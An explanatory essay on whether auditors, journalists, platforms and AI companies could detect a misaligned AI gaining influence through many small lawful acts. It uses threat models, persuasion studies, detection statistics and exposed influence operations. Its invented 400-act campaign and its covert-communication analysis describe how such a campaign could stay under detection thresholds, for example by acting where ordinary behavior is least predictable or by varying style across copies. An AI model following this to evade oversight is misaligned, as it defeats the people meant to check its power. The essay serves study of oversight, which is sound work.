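# Whether watchdog institutions could detect AI influence spread across many small lawful acts

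## What a lawful influence campaign is and what watchdogs look for

A lawful influence campaign is a set of many acts that serve one aim, each lawful on its own. Human organizations often run such campaigns. A company that wants a friendlier regulator might hire lobbyists, fund research, help sympathetic people get useful jobs and answer every public consultation, and in most countries it can legally do all of this openly. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an AI system could do the same for an aim of its own, and gain real power without using force or breaking any rules.

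The job of noticing such a campaign would fall to watchdog institutions, bodies whose work includes exposing or stopping abuses of power. These include auditors, journalists, intelligence services and courts, and online platforms and AI companies now do some of the same work. Most of their investigations start from a discrete violation, a single act that breaks a rule by itself, such as a bribe, a forged invoice or a break-in. A lawful influence campaign contains no such act, so someone would first have to establish that scattered acts belong together (linking, for short) before asking whether the group looks suspicious.

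### How an AI could gain power without breaking a rule

The worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is the usual starting point. Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the versions that perform well on some measure. If one version has an aim for which influence over the world would be useful, it will also perform well, because performing well is how it gets deployed and gains influence. Developers therefore cannot use the measure to tell it apart from a version that simply does the job.

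Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such influence-seeking systems. One reason for concern is that influence is useful for very many aims, few of which match what the developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from pretending to.

The early behavior of these systems matters most to watchdogs. Christiano expects them to gain influence mostly by being useful and looking innocuous. They would provide services that earn money for their owners and give policy advice sensible enough that people keep asking for it. Suppressing them works only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge or reasoning. If humans lose that advantage, they must automate the policing, and the AI that does it may also be seeking influence.

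Only part of the essay describes lawful influence, though. Its main scenario ends in a cascade of failing automated systems, which everybody would notice. Christiano gives the lawful variant a single sentence, saying that "bloodless revolutions" are possible if influence-seekers "operate legally" or by manipulation and deception. One commenter under the essay complained that press coverage had taken "influence" to mean influence over people, when the scenarios could well end with robot armies. The essay makes a decent case that an AI's rise could begin lawfully, but a much weaker one that it could also end lawfully.

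In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument that does not depend on scheming. They introduced the term "gradual disempowerment", in contrast to a sudden loss of human control. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed humans to take part. As machines replace people in work, government and culture, that need weakens, and competition pushes aside whoever refuses to go along. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes this scenario and one other in detail, and identifies an assumption that such accounts share, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. Watchdogs investigating a campaign can look for the single aim behind its many acts, which an unplanned drift does not have.

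Any such campaign would rely heavily on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, most of them attempts to shift people's views on UK policy questions. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

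The same experiments suggest that most of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could present quickly. When the researchers held it to human writing speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell to zero. These were conversations of about 14 minutes with members of the public, so the results may not apply to an official who weighs a contract with colleagues over several months. Still, even the slowed-down AI performed as well as a coached elite debater, and many copies of an AI can run at once.

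### The argument from many independent institutions

How much an AI can achieve through persuasion depends on how power is distributed. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, an AI need only influence the leaders, who then influence everyone below them. Where many separate bodies share power and check one another, an AI has to get past all of them, which is the main reason for optimism.

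Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a full version of this reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organizations do not hand consequential decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less critical work. Existing safeguards on such decisions, from financial controls to safety regulation, then add "multiple layers of protection". Defenders also have AI of their own, and they can examine the internals of a system they distrust, which a detective cannot do with a human suspect. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

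*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by Barak and Edelman from the time of the much weaker model GPT-3, argued that the world is chaotic enough for superior intelligence to bring diminishing returns in long-term strategy. Barak and Edelman concluded that humans with good AI tools could hold their own against an AI that plans years ahead. They also doubted that AI would excel at social manipulation, which they compared to talking a child out of a toy, but the 2026 persuasion results count against that claim. Their point about planning still stands, but it may not help much here, because a campaign of many small acts is not an intricate strategy. Each contract or article adds a little influence whether or not the others succeed, and a failed one sets the campaign back very little.

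How much protection several watchdogs provide together depends on how likely each is to notice a campaign and how independent those chances are. Suppose five institutions each have a 20% chance of noticing. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the five always succeed or fail together, it stays at 20%. If each has only a 1% chance, because all five are looking for violations and there are none, the combined chance is only about 5% even with full independence.

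Watchdogs may not be independent of one another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a fault in their services could cause failures at many firms at once. An audit firm and a newspaper that screen documents with the same model would share its blind spots. The problem would be much worse if that model were itself the misaligned system.

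The low-odds problem seems the more serious one, and an example from Narayanan and Kapoor illustrates it. In a phishing attack, a criminal can use AI to read public profiles, pick targets and write convincing emails. None of these tasks is malicious by itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, which a model that sees one task at a time cannot detect. Narayanan and Kapoor propose defending further downstream, with email filters and security systems that catch the attack when it arrives. A lawful influence campaign has no obvious place downstream for such a filter, because it ends with an agency signing a contract it was entitled to sign, whereas phishing ends with a stolen password.

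The two camps are closer than they may seem. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still describes institutions as an important source of stability, but says they need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose.

### Unlawful, rule-breaking and wholly lawful acts

Influence campaigns can use three kinds of act. Unlawful acts include bribery, fraud, identity theft and hacking. Other acts are lawful but break a platform's rules. In many places, for example, no law forbids running fifty social media accounts under invented names, but most large platforms will remove them. Wholly lawful acts, such as a qualified person applying for a job or a firm bidding honestly for a contract, break neither the law nor anyone's terms of service.

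AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are well placed to perform acts of this last kind. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects them to become "consumers of law", using contracts and courts as businesses do. In Kolt's example of a startup staffed by AI agents, one agent buys market data under contract, another negotiates a license, and either might go to court if the other side defaults. It is also not always clear whether an act is lawful. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, discuss "legal zero-days", undiscovered gaps in the law that an AI might find first.

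Most of the influence campaigns that watchdogs have exposed involved unlawful or rule-breaking acts. For example, staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans online around the 2016 US election. American prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and with identity theft, and platforms removed its accounts because they were fake. We can't infer from this record how common wholly lawful campaigns are, because institutions that search for violations would find the same campaigns whether lawful ones were rare or widespread. Evidence about lawful campaigns therefore has to come indirectly, from related cases and from what each institution is able to see.

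A case from Kenya shows how strongly watchdogs are drawn to violations. *Algorithmic Foreign Influence* (Toma, 2025) is concerned with influence that nobody ordered, and describes how TikTok's recommendation system amplified ethnic tension before the country's 2022 elections without a foreign directive or cyber operation. Yet the evidence that Mozilla Foundation researchers could count was more than 130 videos with hate speech and inflammatory content, much of it the sort of material that platforms ban anyway. It is hard to say what the researchers would have counted if the videos had been mild and accurate.

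### What each institution looks for

Powers and thresholds vary by country, but the general pattern is as follows.

| Institution | What triggers it | What it must show | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | An audit schedule, a risk score or a complaint | That a payment or contract departs from a rule or standard | Demand records, report, refer a case to prosecutors |
| Journalists | A tip, a leak or an odd event | Facts that will stand up to editors and libel law | Publish, but not compel answers |
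| Intelligence services | Signs of a foreign power or a security threat | A link to something within their legal mandate | Watch in secret, warn the government |
| Courts | A case that a prosecutor or private party brings | Every element of a legal wrong, often including intent, by a defendant the law recognizes | Compel evidence, award damages, forbid conduct, punish |
| Online platforms | Unusual account behavior or user reports | A breach of the platform's own rules | Remove posts and accounts |
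| AI companies | Automated flags or outside reports about a model | A breach of the usage policy, or a fault in the model | Close accounts, restrict or retrain the model |

A misaligned AI fits several of these requirements badly, whether or not its acts are lawful. It is not a legal person, and Kolt notes that it can be hard to hold a human liable for what an autonomous agent did. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues observe that concepts such as *mens rea*, the guilty mind that many crimes require, do not apply straightforwardly to AI. Rules on foreign influence depend on identifying a sponsor, meaning the person, company or state that directs a campaign and benefits from it. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act, as Toma explains, covers those who act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal. An AI that acts for itself has no principal, and that possibility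 has become less remote since AI agents acted without instruction in incidents in 2026.

Even laws about advanced AI partly follow the same approach. California's and New York's statutes on the most capable systems both refer to the risk that a model engages in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Kolt cites this wording to show that an AI can behave unlawfully whatever its legal status. A campaign made up only of lawful acts would fall outside that wording.

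### An invented example: 400 acts in a year

In a hypothetical case, an AI system places 60 consultancy contracts, helps 40 people into staff jobs and produces 300 articles, letters and consultation responses over 12 months. All 400 acts make one public agency more dependent on the AI's software. The consultants recommend data formats that suit the software, the new staff already know how to use it, and the texts present it as the sensible choice. Every contract goes through the proper procedure at a fair price, every recruit is qualified, and every text is accurate and follows the rules wherever it appears. The firms and people who put their names to these acts need not know that the acts have anything in common.

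The campaign involves five contracts and three or four hires a month, and about six pieces of writing a week, which is an unremarkable pace. These acts are mixed in with a million comparable ordinary ones, so roughly one act in 2,500 belongs to the campaign. They also reach different institutions. An auditor might examine some of the contracts but would have no reason to read the letters. A platform could see the articles shared on it but none of the contracts. The hires are perhaps the hardest to see, because no institution in the table routinely asks who helped a qualified applicant find a vacancy.

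## The statistics of finding a few hundred linked acts among a million

The invented campaign of 400 acts can show up in data only if its acts differ from ordinary ones. Suppose an analyst scores every act for oddness, for example by how closely a contract's requirements fit a single supplier. Scores for ordinary acts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for campaign acts follow the same curve, but with an average of 0.3. That figure is an assumption, meant to represent acts that lean slightly in one direction but would each pass as normal.

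### Linked and unlinked acts

An alarm set at three standard deviations would be almost useless on single acts. Only about 0.35% of campaign acts would trigger it, or one or two of the 400. About 1,350 of the million ordinary acts would also trigger it by chance, so an investigator who followed up every alarm would examine nearly a thousand ordinary acts for each one from the campaign.

If someone has already linked the 400 acts, the investigator can add up their weak evidence and test them as a group. The signal grows with the number of acts, to 400 × 0.3 = 120, while random variation grows only with the square root, to √400 = 20. The combined signal is therefore 6 standard deviations, which an innocent group would reach about once in a billion tries. Without any links, the investigator can only add up the whole million. The signal is still 120, but the random variation is now √1,000,000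 = 1,000, so the result is 0.12 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice.

More generally, a group of *m* acts that includes *k* campaign acts has a pooled signal of 0.3 × *k* / √*m*.

| What the investigator pools | Campaign acts | All acts in the group | Pooled signal, in deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign's hires | 40 | 40 | 1.9 |
| The campaign's contracts | 60 | 60 | 2.3 |
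| The campaign's texts | 300 | 300 | 5.2 |
| The whole campaign | 400 | 400 | 6.0 |
| The whole campaign plus 1,200 unrelated acts | 400 | 1,600 | 3.0 |
| Everything | 400 | 1,000,000 | 0.12 |

The table shows that linking need not be precise, since a group in which three-quarters of the acts are irrelevant still reaches 3 deviations. But an auditor who linked all 60 contracts and had access to nothing else would see only 2.3 deviations. Even pooling all 400 campaign acts would give only 2 deviations if they averaged 0.1 instead of 0.3.

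Even a fast computer can't replace the linking step by testing every possible group. The number of ways to choose 400 acts from a million has more than 1,500 digits, so some groups will look very unusual by chance. Picking the 400 oddest acts from an entirely innocent million gives a pooled score of about 72 standard deviations, twelve times that of the real campaign. An analyst therefore can't use oddness to form a group and then cite the same oddness as evidence against it. The links have to come from other information, such as a shared address, a common funder or a sequence of dates.

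### Testing for a few odd acts among many

Statisticians have better ways to search a million scores than adding them up. The best known for this purpose is "higher criticism", the statistician John Tukey's name for testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. He taught the idea through a story in which a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should have produced 12.5.

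Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned this into a general method. They count how many results are significant at a given level, compare that count with the number expected by chance, and divide the difference by the usual random variation. They repeat this for a whole range of levels and keep the largest value:

HC = max over α of √n × (fraction significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

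Here *n* is the number of tests and α is the significance level. The method suits cases where the odd items are both rare and weak, and nobody knows in advance how rare or how weak. One application Donoho and Jin had in mind was detecting covert radio signals spread over a few unknown frequencies.

They also describe a detection boundary, building on earlier work by the mathematician Yuri Ingster. With enough data, higher criticism reliably detects signals above this boundary, while every method fails below it. For campaigns of roughly 30 to 1,000 acts in a million, the boundary is approximately √(2 ln(√n / k)) standard deviations, where *n* is the total number of acts and *k* is the number of campaign acts. With 400 campaign acts in a million, √n / k is 2.5, so each act would need to be about 1.35 standard deviations from normal to reach the boundary, four and a half times the assumed 0.3.

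Even 1.35 is too optimistic, because the boundary describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Donoho and Jin show that weak signals are easiest to detect among items scoring above about twice the odd items' average, which here is 2.7. About 3,470 ordinary acts would score that high, give or take 59, and the campaign would add only about 34. If campaign acts averaged 2.5 deviations, the test would work well, because about 32 ordinary acts would score above 4, give or take 6, and the campaign would add 27 more. But fewer than 1% of ordinary acts score 2.5 or higher, so the campaign would no longer consist of inconspicuous acts.

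Donoho and Jin acknowledge that the amount of data required can become "enormous" close to the boundary. In one of their calculations, the signal is detectable in theory, but even with ten billion observations its expected level is still below what pure noise typically reaches. They report a clear success in a simulation with 1,000 signals of about 2.04 standard deviations each among a million observations.

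If the score of each act in the campaign is shifted by 0.3 standard deviations, no test that uses the scores alone can detect the campaign reliably. A standard bound implies that the chance of detection can exceed the chance of a false alarm by only about six percentage points, whatever the test.

Higher criticism can show that some odd items exist without identifying them, which is a serious limitation for an investigator. Donoho and Jin (2014) explain in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* that when signals are rare and weak, methods that pick out individual items find very few. By their asymptotic theory, each of the 400 campaign acts would have to be about 4 standard deviations from the norm to be identified with few mistakes. Knowing only that some genes among thousands matter is still useful to geneticists, because it shows that further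 study is worthwhile, but a newspaper or a court could do very little with a finding that something is wrong somewhere in a million lawful acts.

### Looking for links between pairs

Comparing acts with one another uses information that is lost when each act is scored separately, but it requires many more comparisons. A million acts form about 500 billion pairs, of which only 79,800 join two campaign acts. If a method wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it will produce about 500,000 false links, roughly six times the number of true links.

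True links cluster, which makes a campaign easier to detect than the number of false links suggests. Those 500,000 false links would give the average act just one. If the method also finds 5% of the true links, each campaign act would have about 20 links to other campaign acts and stand out clearly from the background. Online platforms rely on the same effect when they search for clusters of accounts.

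Donoho and Jin tested a version of this idea in a simulation. They generated 500 observations for each of 1,000 variables and hid a small group of correlated variables among them. The hidden groups ranged from 5 variables with a correlation of 0.25 to 135 variables with a correlation of 0.05. They applied higher criticism to all the pairwise correlations and considered the detection satisfactory in every case.

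Their method needs repeated observations, however. An investigator might have 500 observations of a firm that bids for work every week, but only one of a particular contract or job application. Actors with long histories should therefore be easier to link than single acts, and a campaign that uses many firms and people once each would be the hardest to link.

Another obstacle is that a pattern may be present in the data but take an algorithm too long to find. *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs* (2014) studies this problem for a small, densely connected group hidden in a large random network. In practice the bigger problem is probably that false links are not random. Firms share accountants, consultants and software, so innocent acts form clusters too.

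### How much activity a background can hide

Communications engineers have studied detection from the hider's side. In the standard setting, Alice wants to send Bob a message over a noisy radio channel without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that over *n* uses of the channel, the number of bits Alice can hide grows only with √n. If she tries to send more, as *n* increases either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can no longer read the message reliably.

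In the proof, each use of the channel gives Willie statistical evidence proportional to the square of Alice's power when that power is low. Over *n* uses, the total evidence is proportional to *n* times that square. To keep the total constant as *n* grows, Alice must reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n. Her total transmission, power multiplied by *n*, then grows as √n.

The pooling arithmetic has the same form. If an AI were willing to let its total signal reach 1 deviation, it could hide about 3,300 acts of oddness 0.3 among a million ordinary ones, or about 33,000 among 100 million. The hidden share falls from 0.33% to 0.033%, which favors the watchdog in relative terms. A larger background still gives the AI better cover, because the number of acts it takes to sway one agency presumably doesn't depend on how busy the rest of the country is. Running a campaign in less time reduces its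 cover, since fewer ordinary acts surround it.

Better knowledge of ordinary activity reduces what can stay hidden. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) let Willie first subtract everything he can predict about the public traffic on the channel. Halving the variance of what remains then halves the length of the message Alice can hide. A watchdog could similarly predict routine contracts from budgets and seasons. But if the remaining variance changes over time, Alice can adapt, and her best plan is to use four times as much power when that variance is twice as large. By analogy, an AI would do best to act where ordinary behavior is hardest to predict.

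The square-root law also favors the watchdog, because it assumes that Willie knows how noisy the channel normally is. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes an exception, in which Alice hides her message in the timing of items in a queue and shares a long enough secret key with Bob. The amount she can hide then grows in direct proportion to *n*. Ahmadi and colleagues list other conditions that can have this effect, including uncertain noise and deliberate jamming. Public life seems closer to these exceptions than to a well-measured radio channel. If nobody can predict the number of comparable acts in a normal year to within 1%, that uncertainty alone could hide 10,000 acts in a million.

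Bob and Alice share a secret codebook, which lets Bob read a message that Willie can't detect. In Bash and colleagues' model, the codebook is the only part of the system that Willie doesn't know. The equivalent for an influence campaign would be the list of its 400 acts. If an insider leaked that list, investigators would go from 0.12 deviations to 6.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose software has linked the acts well, sorting them into 5,000 candidate groups, one of which is a real campaign. The investigator has a respectable test that wrongly flags an innocent group 0.1% of the time and catches a real campaign 80% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, the test reaches 80% when the group contains about 170 of the campaign's 400 acts and no unrelated ones.

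On average the test will flag about 5 innocent groups (0.001 × 4,999) and 0.8 real ones. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore 0.8 / 5.8, or about one in seven. This assumes that a campaign exists. If there were only a one-in-ten chance of that, about one alarm in 64 would be right.

Computer security has struggled with this problem for decades. In 2000 the researcher Stefan Axelsson argued that an intrusion detection system needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to be useful, because real intrusions are so rare among ordinary events. Statisticians call overlooking this rarity the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found the problem still present two decades later, and complained that there was no clear understanding of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

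In this example, half of the alarms would be correct if the false-alarm rate were about one in 6,250. A fully linked campaign with a signal of 6 standard deviations would pass that stricter test more than 99% of the time. For a partly linked campaign, the investigator could instead run a second test on fresh evidence. If 80% of real campaigns and 5% of innocent groups passed the second test, about 72% of the groups that passed both tests would be real campaigns.

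The second test only helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Asking the same question of the same data would mostly repeat the same mistakes. Fresh evidence often means bank records or interviews, and some institutions can't demand those without a suspected violation. People in the innocent groups would also be investigated without having done anything unlawful, or even unusual.

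### When many people use the same AI

So far, the only innocent explanation considered for an odd group has been chance. A statistician can account for chance fairly easily by calculating how often it produces a given pattern. Among 5,000 innocent groups, for example, the oddest will typically score about 3.6 standard deviations. Coordination, in which acts resemble or follow one another because of a shared plan, would explain a much higher score. But people who have never met may also act alike because they asked the same AI model for help.

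Even a slight resemblance of this kind makes the test much less reliable. Suppose that any two acts in an innocent group have oddness scores with a correlation of 0.01, because the people behind them used the same model. The total score for 400 acts then has about five times the variance it would have if the acts were independent (1 + 399 × 0.01 = 4.99). The campaign's pooled signal falls from 6 standard deviations to 2.7. If the investigator doesn't know about the correlation and keeps the same threshold, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 8%. Across 5,000 such groups, that means over 400 false alarms instead of 5.

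*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of models with people for judging how alike the users of AI models become. The researchers gave 16 language models and 301 people simple open requests, such as naming a city or a color. With no reward for matching, two people gave the same answer 14% of the time, two copies of the same model 58%, and two different models 37%. The models were from 2025, and naming a color is very different from drafting a contract, but the experiment has a human baseline, which much of this research lacks.

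Evidence from longer texts is more contested. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to measure similarity. Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from different companies used some identical phrases when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

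Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. They examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains after this correction. Their own data also showed answers concentrating on a favorite idea. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle whether the "hivemind" is real. Their criticism applies to watchdogs too, because a similarity score means little until someone has measured how similar innocent acts on the same subject would be.

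Finished human work matters most to a watchdog, and people may edit it heavily before they submit it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) is the closest available match to the letters and consultation responses in the example. After the platform gave users a built-in AI writing tool, the average similarity between petitions, which came from different people with different causes, rose by 0.056 from a base of 0.240, an increase of 23%. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which AI assistance made people's writing more alike and also influenced the views they expressed. A shared tool could thus push many strangers' texts toward the same views as well as the same style.

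The effect may be weaker for underlying choices than for wording. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that, in programming contests, common AI tools may standardize how people write their solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they pursue. If that holds more widely, similar strategy is somewhat better evidence of a plan than similar wording, which is poor evidence.

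Decisions that people hand over entirely to AI may be more closely correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are larger or come from the same company. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. The two studies differ on how much the company matters, but both suggest that stronger models are more alike, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.7. Forecasters who answer the same question should agree more than firms that write different contracts,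 but a correlation of 0.01 between such firms seems plausible.

A watchdog that searched only for similar texts could flag innocent users of a popular AI tool and miss a careful campaign, because the campaign's texts might look less uniform than theirs. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded their subjects for giving different answers, copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people, but those copies could not communicate. An AI running a campaign could assign each of its copies a different style, while hundreds of unconnected citizens who ask one assistant for a letter have nobody to tell them to vary it.

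A fairer test would compare a suspicious group with other people who used the same model for the same kind of task. If the group's acts are no more alike than those of the other users, the shared model is enough to explain the similarity. Signs of a division of labor would point toward a plan, for instance if the consultants repeatedly chose data formats that suited contracts nobody had yet announced. The comparison fails if the shared model is the misaligned system. It could then use any user's request to nudge an agency toward the same software, and the comparison group would include acts from the campaign. Investigators would have to compare the model's users with people who used a different model or none, and would first need to know which model, if any, each person had used.

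## How platforms and AI companies find accounts that act together

Online platforms already try to link separate acts by social media accounts, using a method researchers call coordination detection. It compares accounts, picks out pairs that behave too similarly to be independent, and groups those pairs into clusters for people to investigate. AI companies do similar work on their own customers' accounts, and they can also read what each customer asked the model to do.

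Platforms and AI companies both exposed covert campaigns in 2026, but those campaigns relied on fake identities or fabricated news, and some were careless. It is much less clear how well the companies' detection methods would work against a careful AI that used real people and accurate information.

### Coordination detection, step by step

An investigator first chooses which accounts to compare and which traces of their activity to use, such as shared links, timing, wording or technical infrastructure. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) used seven kinds of activity, such as posting the same link or replying to the same post. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) added the third-party apps through which accounts post, and found that detection improved modestly but consistently.

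This step assumes that the campaign leaves the chosen trace where the investigator can see it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that begins with only the most influential users. This reduces the number of comparisons but could miss a campaign spread across many obscure accounts.

The next step is to score how similar each pair of accounts is. A computer lists what each account did and compares the lists, so two accounts that reposted mostly the same posts get a high score. As *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out, this method assumes that legitimate users behave somewhat differently from one another online. That assumption weakens as more people write with the same few AI models.

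Investigators use the scores to build a network in which each tie joins two similar accounts, then discard the weaker ties. One study that Di Marco and colleagues draw on kept the top 1% of ties. This cutoff is convenient, but it always keeps some ties, even if every account acts independently.

Iannucci and colleagues instead estimate how often two independent accounts would act so close together in time. The estimate depends on what counts as ordinary behavior. One of their models assumes people keep to their usual hours, so two people who both post at lunchtime don't look suspicious. Another accounts for the popularity of each post, so two people who share a viral post within minutes don't either. The researchers applied four such models to 26 operations that a platform had already identified. Coordination should have been easy to detect in 36% to 84% of the networks, depending on the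 model.

Finally, an algorithm sorts the remaining ties into clusters, and people review the clusters. The review matters because the algorithm will find clusters in almost any data. Iannucci and colleagues found unusually dense groups in nearly every network, whether or not those groups were the known operation. When they combined all seven traces, typically only 4% to 22% of the flagged accounts belonged to the operation.

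Reviewers therefore look for further evidence that accounts are acting together. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how investigators connected two groups of accounts on X. Accounts in one group had reposted a message from the other, and both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted that post were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

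Reviewers also need a reason to act beyond coordination itself, because fans and party members coordinate too, and a popular joke can make strangers act alike. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as an effort in which fake accounts are central. Di Marco and colleagues studied accounts that acted alike during the 2019 UK general election, but could not establish whether they were authentic. A lawful influence campaign might pass this review even if the algorithm found it, because the reviewers would see real people making accurate statements.

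### How large and how similar a group has to be

Iannucci and colleagues also calculated which groups anyone could find. They give each pair of accounts a score of −ln *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that two independent accounts would act at least as closely together. Independent pairs average 0 on this score, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that *n* accounts include a group of *k* coordinated ones, and that pairs within the group average μ. For fairly small groups, there are two thresholds:

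No method is reliable if μ < √(2 ln(*n* / *k*) / (*k* − 1))

Fast methods work if μ > √*n* / (*k* − 1)

The two thresholds are about 0.3 and 1.0 when 100 of 10,000 accounts are coordinated, and about 0.8 and 5.3 when only 20 are. Between the thresholds, detection may be possible in principle, but the fast methods in the study fail, and checking every possible group would take far too long.

Accounts that act together are easier to detect than the single acts in the invented campaign, because 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs and each pair supplies some evidence through what the two accounts did with the same posts or links. A person who applies for one job leaves no similar record to compare with anyone else's.

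In theory, combining *M* independent and equally strong traces divides both thresholds by √*M*, or about 2.6 for all seven. The real improvement was smaller because a typical pair had usable evidence for only 1.34 of the seven traces, and different parts of an operation used different tactics.

In practice, detection was mediocre. The researchers measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) with recall (the share of the operation's accounts that the method flags). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. Across all the single-trace networks, the best of their four models had a median F1 of 0.40, about the same as the best of 20 earlier methods, even though the researchers told the algorithm how many accounts to look for. It did better on some traces than others, with a median of 0.62 when it compared only which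 posts accounts had reposted. In networks that the theory rated hard or impossible, the median was at most 0.04.

Surprisingly, the crudest models of ordinary behavior found the operations best, which suggests that the operators had not imitated normal timing. Iannucci and colleagues say this may be because platforms catch only the operations that hide badly, or because the way other researchers sampled the ordinary accounts exaggerated the difference between them and the operations. If the first explanation is right, even these modest scores overstate how well the method would work against a careful campaign.

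### What gave recent campaigns away

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's model, Claude. In one, a French advertising agency called LKM Company ran about 70 fake news sites, with a matching X account for each and more than 250 other accounts to comment on their stories. The agency published at least 8,913 articles on the sites in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

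On September 11, 2025, the agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, a sign that they were coordinated. Anthropic could connect the sites to a single Claude account because the agency had registered their domains within ten weeks and hosted them all together. A more careful operator could have staggered the articles and paid for separate hosting.

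Another operation, which Anthropic linked to the Istanbul technology company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold election manipulation in Malaysia as a commercial service. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, and it used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Each fake account behaved normally for a while before the operators used it. Anthropic says its internal detections found the operation, and it does not mention any public mistake by the operators. They seem to have exposed themselves by building the platform with Claude, because their requests described what it was for.

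One person ran the Bangladeshi operation, rotating among 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection. The operator's program, fake_news_3.py, requested 15 headlines, 3 false stories and 15 image descriptions every time. The operator had also written that "no one knows the news is fake." Anthropic found the operation during an internal investigation and does not name a single decisive mistake. The fixed batches were probably the most useful clue, since they meant that separate accounts made the same pattern of requests.

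Ordinary promotional posts led to the exposure of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, requested comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Many of the comments promoted the institute.

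Investigators followed the posts to the institute's website, where they found much stronger evidence. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copies of work from elsewhere, some under the wrong names. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", which suggested machine translation because "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

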